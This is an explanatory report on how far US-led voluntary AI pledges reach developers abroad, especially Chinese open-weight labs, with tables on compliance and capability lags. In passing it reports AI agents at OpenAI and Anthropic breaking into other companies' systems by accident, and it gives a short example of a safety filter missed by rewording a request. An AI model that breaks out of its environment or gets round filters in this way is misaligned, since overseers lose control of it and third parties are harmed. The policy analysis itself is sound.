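# AI development outside the United States and the reach of US-led AI agreements

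## US-led AI agreements and the developers outside them

The United States has mostly governed advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through voluntary pledges, in which companies publicly promise to follow safety practices that no statute requires. The most recent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on their models and outside audits of those controls, but the promises are not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times noted. On 24 October Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it described, perhaps generously, as comparable to leading proprietary models on several tests. Moonshot offered the model immediately through its website and apps and planned to publish it for download by 4 November, according to The Tribune's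 *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had not signed the Accord, and no auditor or board committee that the six American companies appoint has any standing to examine K3.1 Pro.

Many other models also come from developers that have not signed. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month of 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down. A non-signatory is any developer, in any country, that has not joined the agreement under discussion, so the term also covers some American companies. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both attended the White House meeting without signing.

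### Basic terms

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the program gives useful answers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time, so a model can lose the label when rivals pass it. An overall ranking can mislead, because a model that trails the leaders in general may come close to them in one dangerous skill. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, allowed for this in a release policy it published on 3 December 2026. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), under the policy the company will rate each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.

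Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. People use a closed model through the developer's website or API (a connection for other programs), so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer, and the download may not include the online service's filters. DeepSeek therefore plans to test any model it is considering releasing for download with those filters switched off, and its approval of a model for the website will not cover release of the weights.

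Some developers attach conditions to models they release for download. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.3 under a licence that requires a safety review from providers with revenue above $10 billion, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. A developer can sue over a breach of such a licence but cannot disable a downloaded copy. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) pointed out that tracking use or adding safeguards is hard once the weights are released.

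Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers can do this without the stronger model's weights by sending it a large number of requests and training their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, NDTV Profit reported.

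Compute is the processing needed to train or run a model, and the word also covers the chips that do it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, and running the model takes two. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule then counts only those active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active, according to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Running it would therefore take about 142 billion operations per token. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, training would have taken roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

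The rule can be inaccurate because it assumes that a model uses each active parameter once per token. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.4 passes its data through 28 of its layers twice, which adds processing without adding parameters. A model's size is therefore a poor measure of the compute behind it.

Compute also differs from weights and outputs because chips are physical goods, while weights and outputs can be sent abroad over an ordinary internet connection. A government can restrict foreign sales of chips through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods to buyers in other countries.

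### The main developers outside the United States

| Developer | Country | Recent model | Are the weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash 1017 (October 2026) | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Promised by 4 November 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | Not at launch; promised after safety work, with no date |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | No |
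| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September 2026) | Yes |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Command A Reasoning (August 2025) | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Falcon-H1 (May 2025) | Yes |
| MBZUAI and G42 | United Arab Emirates | K2 Think (September 2025) | Yes |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | K-EXAONE (January 2026) | Yes |

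The French, Canadian, Emirati and South Korean entries date from 2025 and the start of 2026, and newer models may have replaced them. The Chinese entries all date from September to November 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists the DeepSeek model among that month's open releases, and *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers Xiaomi's. Moonshot's promise has a precedent, since it published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3 on 27 July, as Chang reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026).

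Chinese developers built much of their following on open weights, but in late 2026 several of them became more cautious about releasing them. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba had not published the weights of any Max model until Qwen3.8-Max in August, and it still plans to open smaller Qwen4 models. Z.ai says it will publish GLM-5.4 when it has finished making the model safer. DeepSeek has not announced that it will close any model, but its December policy allows it to withhold the weights of its most capable ones, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

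Xataka interprets Z.ai's delay as mainly commercial. It argues that the company has won its audience and can now charge for access, with safety as the official reason. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, since both favour withholding the weights. The difference would become clearer if a competitor undercut the company, because a developer seeking revenue might then open its next model, while one concerned about misuse would still have a reason to keep it closed.

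One identifiable company controls a closed model, so that company or its government can make and keep promises about the model in negotiations. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can make such promises only about its future models.

### Company pledges, allied arrangements and agreements with rivals

US-led instruments differ in who makes the promise, and that largely settles what the promise can be about.

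Company pledges are commitments made by the firms themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the Accord as continuing the approach President Biden took in July and September 2023, when he brokered voluntary safety commitments from similar companies. Pledges can specify in detail how a laboratory tests and guards a model, because the people who run the laboratory are signing, but they apply only to firms that choose to sign.

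The leading arrangement among allied governments on technology and supply is Pax Silica, which the United States announced in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to semiconductors. The signatories of the original *Pax Silica Declaration* also recognised that trustworthy AI systems matter to their mutual security. On 15 November 2026 the United States went further, signing the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories called the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups, according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They also committed to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer of AI technology, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.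 The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* placed the declaration in the context of growing competition with China.

These commitments concern who may obtain the technology. They do not require LG in South Korea or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi to test a model before releasing it, although one of the five proposed working groups, on security and resilience, could conceivably address testing. France, home to Mistral, and Canada, home to Cohere, are not among the ten countries.

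Of these instruments, only an agreement with a rival government could secure binding duties for DeepSeek or Alibaba, because Beijing would have to impose them. Little of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By 2 October, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

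### Coverage, compliance and effect

The effectiveness of any of these agreements depends on three things: which relevant developers it binds (coverage), whether those developers do what they promised (compliance), and how much it reduces risk, given what everyone else does (effect). An agreement can do well on one and fail on another, so a list of famous signatories is weak evidence that it works.

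The coverage test depends on which developers count as "relevant". If only the most capable model in existence poses a danger, the relevant developers are a handful of companies, and six signatures may cover most of them. If a model with last year's capabilities can do the harm, every developer of a good open-weight model is relevant, and so are many of the firms that run such models. The Accord purports to speak for companies "training and deploying frontier models", but Crowell & Moring point out that few companies train these models while a great many deploy them. A count of laboratories would omit Revolut, the British financial company, which Xataka reported had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers.

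The Accord's signatories met Trump administration officials on 3 December 2026 and set dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees, the last of them 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until those dates pass, observers can judge little about compliance beyond the signatories' intentions. Compliance with allied arrangements depends largely on enforcement by governments, and the early signs are poor. In November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally moving Nvidia's AI chips to China, the third time that year he had authorised such action, by Business Today's count. Nine partners will not find it easy to stop this trade if the United States has trouble doing so itself.

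Effect is the hardest to measure because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody signed. In an invented example, criminals attempt 100 cyberattacks a year with the signatories' models, and new controls block 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 attacks are then carried out with an open-weight model that works equally well, the agreement has prevented only 20, a quarter of what the signatories would count in their own records, even though they complied in full. Some attackers already use models from several developers at once. NDTV Profit relays a Forbes report that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents running on DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude against as many as 100 organisations. One case cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that such attackers can switch between models easily.

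OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed accidents in which their own AI agents broke into other companies' systems. A control that keeps an OpenAI agent inside its test environment removes that risk whatever Moonshot does, because an accident involves no attacker who could switch to another developer's model. The absence of Chinese signatories therefore weakens the Accord far more as a protection against deliberate misuse than against runaway agents at American laboratories. Their absence also matters if the controls slow the signatories down, since non-signatories can then gain ground on them.

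Non-signatories can also raise or lower the risk by how they respond to events. A DeepSeek engineer who worked on the V4.1 models rejected Amodei's call for pacing (deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models), saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. But DeepSeek later published its conditions for releasing weights, and Moonshot says it removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training to make the model less useful for attacks. Moonshot tested this measure itself, and the result has not been independently confirmed. Neither company had signed the Accord, and the timing alone does not show that the Accord caused their caution.

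## Working out whom a pledge binds and to what

A pledge's coverage depends as much on its wording as on who signed it. Readers can find its limits by asking, in order, which companies signed, which of their models the text covers, what the companies must do, who checks that they have done it, and what happens if they have not. A reader can stop early if the developer never signed or the text leaves out models like the one in question, because the duties then do not apply to that model.

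The table applies these steps to the commitments the White House obtained from companies in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments announced at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the Accord.

| Step | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | The Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, mostly American | 20 companies: 11 American, 9 from China, the UAE, South Korea, France and Canada | 6 American companies |
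| Models in scope | July version: models more powerful than the industry frontier. September version: models more powerful than the signatory's own best | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Models of companies "training and deploying frontier models" |
| Main duties | Test models, share information, guard weights, report publicly | Publish a safety framework, set risk limits, hold back models that exceed them | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
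| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The company, with outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate" | An auditor or evaluator that works with the company |
| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty, though companies promise to fix problems they find |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Canada's Cohere, and Apple joined in July 2024. No Chinese company took part. The signatories made eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the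 same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

The July text covered only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that always stayed a few months behind the frontier could therefore sign and never have a model in scope. Suppose the industry's best model scores 100 on some overall measure and a signatory's best model scores 80. If the signatory then builds a model that scores 95, the commitments do not apply to the new model.

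In September the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. In the example, the model that scores 95 would be covered because the company's previous best scored 80. The new wording still left out any smaller or cheaper model a company released alongside its best one, even if criminals found that model useful.

The July clause is also ambiguous about time. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers almost any serious model of 2026, since it will be more powerful than GPT-4. If "current" means the present at any given time, the clause covers only a model more powerful than any other in the world. The second reading fits the phrase "industry frontier" better, but a company and a critic could defend different readings.

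### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

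The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group was already doing more of what the commitments cover as part of its ordinary business. If they are right, signing changed the companies' behaviour less than a reader might infer from the scores.

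The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which developers abroad could use if they stole them. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper's average score for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but only 17% is possible with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds.

The study is a better guide to what companies disclose than to how they behave. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not show that a company's security was poor, and companies have good reason to say little about how they guard their weights. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never promised to publish proof. High scores can mislead too, since many of the fourteen companies with full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images got them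 because they made no such products.

Five of the Accord's six signatories were in the study (xAI had not signed in 2023), and their scores average 71%. The Accord has thus attracted companies with a better record of disclosure than most. But Microsoft, which scored above that average, and Amazon, which scored only slightly below it at 67%, have not joined the Accord.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

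The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the 16 original signatories by country. Seven were from outside the United States: Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These appear to be the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not among the 20 signatories.

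On paper, the duties go further than those of 2023. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France, which took place in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set out which severe risks it would consider intolerable, how it would tell that a model was approaching them, and what it would do then. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own limits, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

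Under the commitments, each company sets its own limits. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and share with them details it cannot publish. The commitments define the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. They therefore gave neither the British nor the South Korean government a right to inspect Zhipu's models.

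The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether the document is public. The table below is based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list as of December 2025. Some companies may have published frameworks since then.

| Headquarters | Signatories | Published a safety framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM (summarised existing practices only), Inflection |
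| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | 2 | Naver | Samsung (published one for on-device AI only) |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | 1 | Cohere | None |
| France | 1 | None | Mistral |

Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the nine others. Part of the gap may reflect habit, since several companies had begun publishing such documents in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Being behind the frontier is a weak excuse for not publishing, even if some companies might have felt they had nothing dangerous enough to write about, because Cohere, G42 and Naver were not leading the field either and still published. With only nine non-American signatories, one or two late publications would noticeably change the comparison, but the gap suggests that a foreign signature on a voluntary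 text is worth less than it appears.

Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that a company has kept its pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported shortly after the deadline that most of the original 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. Meta and xAI are on METR's list of companies with a framework, but METR says that listing a document does not mean it endorses the contents.

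The scope clause has a milder form of the weakness in the July 2023 text. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that equals the leading models is now in scope, whereas in July 2023 it had to surpass them. A model slightly behind them is still outside the scope. The definition does not say how close counts as a match or which tests to use.

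### The Accord's four layers

The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which reprinted much of its text. Trump signed it alongside the six companies' executives. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. It monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways.
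2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Under the Accord, an outsider examines every signatory and reports to directors who do not run the laboratory, which is an important improvement on the earlier texts. In 2023 nobody had the job of checking, and the Seoul text left outside evaluation largely to the companies' discretion. The Accord's first layer also covers training, so a company has to monitor a model before any customer can use it.

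However, the auditor checks only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company builds a filter to catch requests that mention a nerve agent by name. If the filter blocks the auditor's test requests, the company passes, even if a request that describes the same chemical without naming it would get through. A good auditor might point this out, but the quoted text does not require the company to set a stricter goal.

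The signatories have no common auditor either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord neither establishes a government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may eventually solve this. Until then, clean audits at Google and xAI could mean quite different things.

The four layers also set no level of risk at which a company must stop developing or withhold a model, though the Seoul commitments at least required companies to choose one for themselves. Nor do the layers require a company to publish what its auditor finds. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges include some public account of compliance, such as a report six months after signing. Without one, a researcher repeating their study for the Accord would again have to rely on whatever the companies chose to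 disclose.

### What follows a breach of the Accord

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of the instructions the companies took away from the White House as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they left the matter to Congress and set no date.

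Consumer law might supply a penalty that the Accord lacks. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices, so the Federal Trade Commission could in principle argue that a company misled its customers by advertising an audit that never took place. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge, because the Commission would have to prove a vague word false. The Act can also apply to foreign companies whose conduct is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States. But a developer that never signed the Accord has not claimed to follow it, so its failure to do so would not be deceptive.

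### The gaps inside the United States

All six signatories of the Accord also made the Seoul commitments. Five other American companies made those commitments but have not signed the Accord: Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Magic and Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting.

Microsoft and Amazon have published safety frameworks, so they remain publicly committed to some precautions, but they have not promised an outside audit or a board committee. Both rent computing to customers who use it to run other developers' models, and they have no obligations under the Accord in that role. A government that wanted to extend the Accord could begin with these companies, which already operate under American law, before approaching anyone in Beijing.

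### Testing by the US government

The Accord's auditors are private, and the US government tests models under separate arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models directly. Of the 16 companies, Wang and colleagues credited only these two with sharing non-public information with the government by the end of 2024.

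In August 2026 the Trump administration added a voluntary review of models before release. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days, and officials from across the administration examine it in a high-security environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the meeting that agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the rules, and an order that Trump issued in June allows it to classify the tests that determine which models qualify. Outsiders therefore do not know which models are in scope and cannot complete the second of the five steps.

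The review reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models that pose a risk to national security, so it would leave out the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. Some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Both effects are plausible, and the first would help open-weight developers while the second would hurt them.

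People who otherwise disagree have criticized the review's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argued that rules known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, objected that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. If Thierer is right, the review is stricter in practice than its voluntary label suggests, but only for companies that care about the administration's goodwill.

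### One Chinese model under all three texts

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model is a useful test case because Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Z.ai did not sign the White House commitments of 2023, so they do not apply to GLM-5.2. Even if Z.ai had signed the July version, it would probably not have covered GLM-5.2, because the leading American models were more capable overall. The September version would have covered GLM-5.2 if the model was better than Z.ai's previous best. Z.ai would then have had to test the model for dangerous abilities and report on its limits. It could still have published the weights, because the security commitment protects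 only proprietary and unreleased weights.

The Seoul commitments bind Z.ai, but it has a good argument that they do not cover GLM-5.2. They cover only models that match the most advanced ones, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 "lags behind the U.S. frontier". Z.ai's duty to publish a safety framework is harder to avoid, because it made that promise as a company and the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten months later, METR's list still had no framework from Z.ai. The company published none for GLM-5.2 either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

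Whether its successor, GLM-5.3, matches the most advanced models in cybersecurity depends on the test. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures the ability to find software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

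Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These steps resemble what a Seoul framework is supposed to produce. But because Z.ai had published no framework, outsiders could not know which test result, if any, would have led it to withhold the weights permanently.

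Z.ai has not signed the Accord. If it had, an auditor might have found weaknesses in GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Z.ai could then have corrected these faults on its own website, but not in downloaded copies.

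The August review would apparently have excluded GLM-5.2 because its weights are open. For the same reason, CAISI did not need Z.ai's agreement to test it. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. Its report is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release, so CAISI could warn defenders about the model but could not influence Z.ai's decision to release it.

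## Measuring how far behind developers outside the United States are

CAISI estimated a capability lag when it found that GLM-5.2 resembled an American model from six months earlier. A capability lag is the time between the leading model reaching a level of performance and a given follower reaching it, and it indicates how soon outsiders are likely to have what the leaders have today. Evaluators also state gaps in points, the difference between two models' scores on the same test, which indicates how different the models are now. A follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in points whenever the leaders speed up.

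### Converting points into months

The conversion needs one more number, the rate at which the leading score rises:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most widely used scale for this, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many tests into one score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 7-point gap is about 6 months of progress. Models that do not reason step by step before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be 14 months.

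A second method, which needs no rate, counts the months between the release of the first American model to reach the follower's score and the release of the follower. The table applies both methods to a Chinese and a European model, using scores from Epoch AI's data on open-weight models and its comparison of the United States and China.

| | Kimi K2.6 (China, April 2026) | Mistral Medium 3 (France, May 2025) |
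|---|---|---|
| Score | 151.6 | 134.9 |
| Best American score at the time | 157.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 146.8 (o3) |
| Gap | 6.1 points | 11.9 points |
| Lag at 14 points a year | 5 months | 10 months |
| First American model at that level | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 |
| Lag by first match | 5 months | 8 months |

Kimi K2.6 was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index when Moonshot released it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, that raised the lag from 5 months to almost 7, although Moonshot's model had not changed. The figure for Mistral is less certain. Epoch's margin of error for Medium 3 runs from 124.9 to 136.5. The low end is about the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, which would make the lag more than two years. Mistral has since released newer models, including Mistral Large 3.

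The two methods can also disagree for a whole group of models. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take seven months. The two lags probably differ because the leading score rises in jumps. It stood at about 150 from August to mid-November 2025 and then gained more than 9 points in five months, a pace at which 8 points takes about four and a half months. Epoch illustrates an 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An earlier Epoch AI estimate gave a gap of 7 points and a lag of three months, though 7 points would take six months at 14 points a year. Anyone quoting one of these lags should therefore say which method produced it.

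### Lags measured since 2025

Government institutes now publish estimates of the lag too. CAISI (2026) published its test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, two months before its report on GLM-5.2. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI added a separate index for cyber skills and reports the index's October result in *Open-weight models*.

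| Evaluator | Date | Models tested | Skills | Lag behind leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
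| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

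The nine benchmarks in that report covered cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. The gap varied widely between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by only 100% to 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but by 78% to 44% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another. The measured lag would have been much shorter if the index had given more weight to mathematics.

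UK AISI used two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and they have no active defenders.

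UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether open-weight developers could repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 is consistent with that warning, although Epoch used different tests.

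There is no official estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below those models. In the same simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the best models managed in 20 cases on average. But K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which may matter more than its average to a defender with a small and poorly protected network.

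### Gaps stated as percentages

Some of the most quoted figures make the gap look very small. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the leading American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model on Arena in March 2026. Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. If the leading model's rating was about 1,500, a 2.7% advantage is about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that 56% unchanged but reduce the advantage to 1.6%, so the 2.7% figure is close to meaningless. The 56% is more informative, but it describes which answers people like, and many of their questions may be too easy to distinguish the best models.

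Bloomberg Intelligence found that the American lead on LiveBench, which scores models' answers to questions and puzzles, shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. These results are the best evidence against a wide lag, because they track the same test over time and V4.1 Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models. But only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the 2.3-point gap cannot be converted into months without knowing how quickly the leading models' scores rise.

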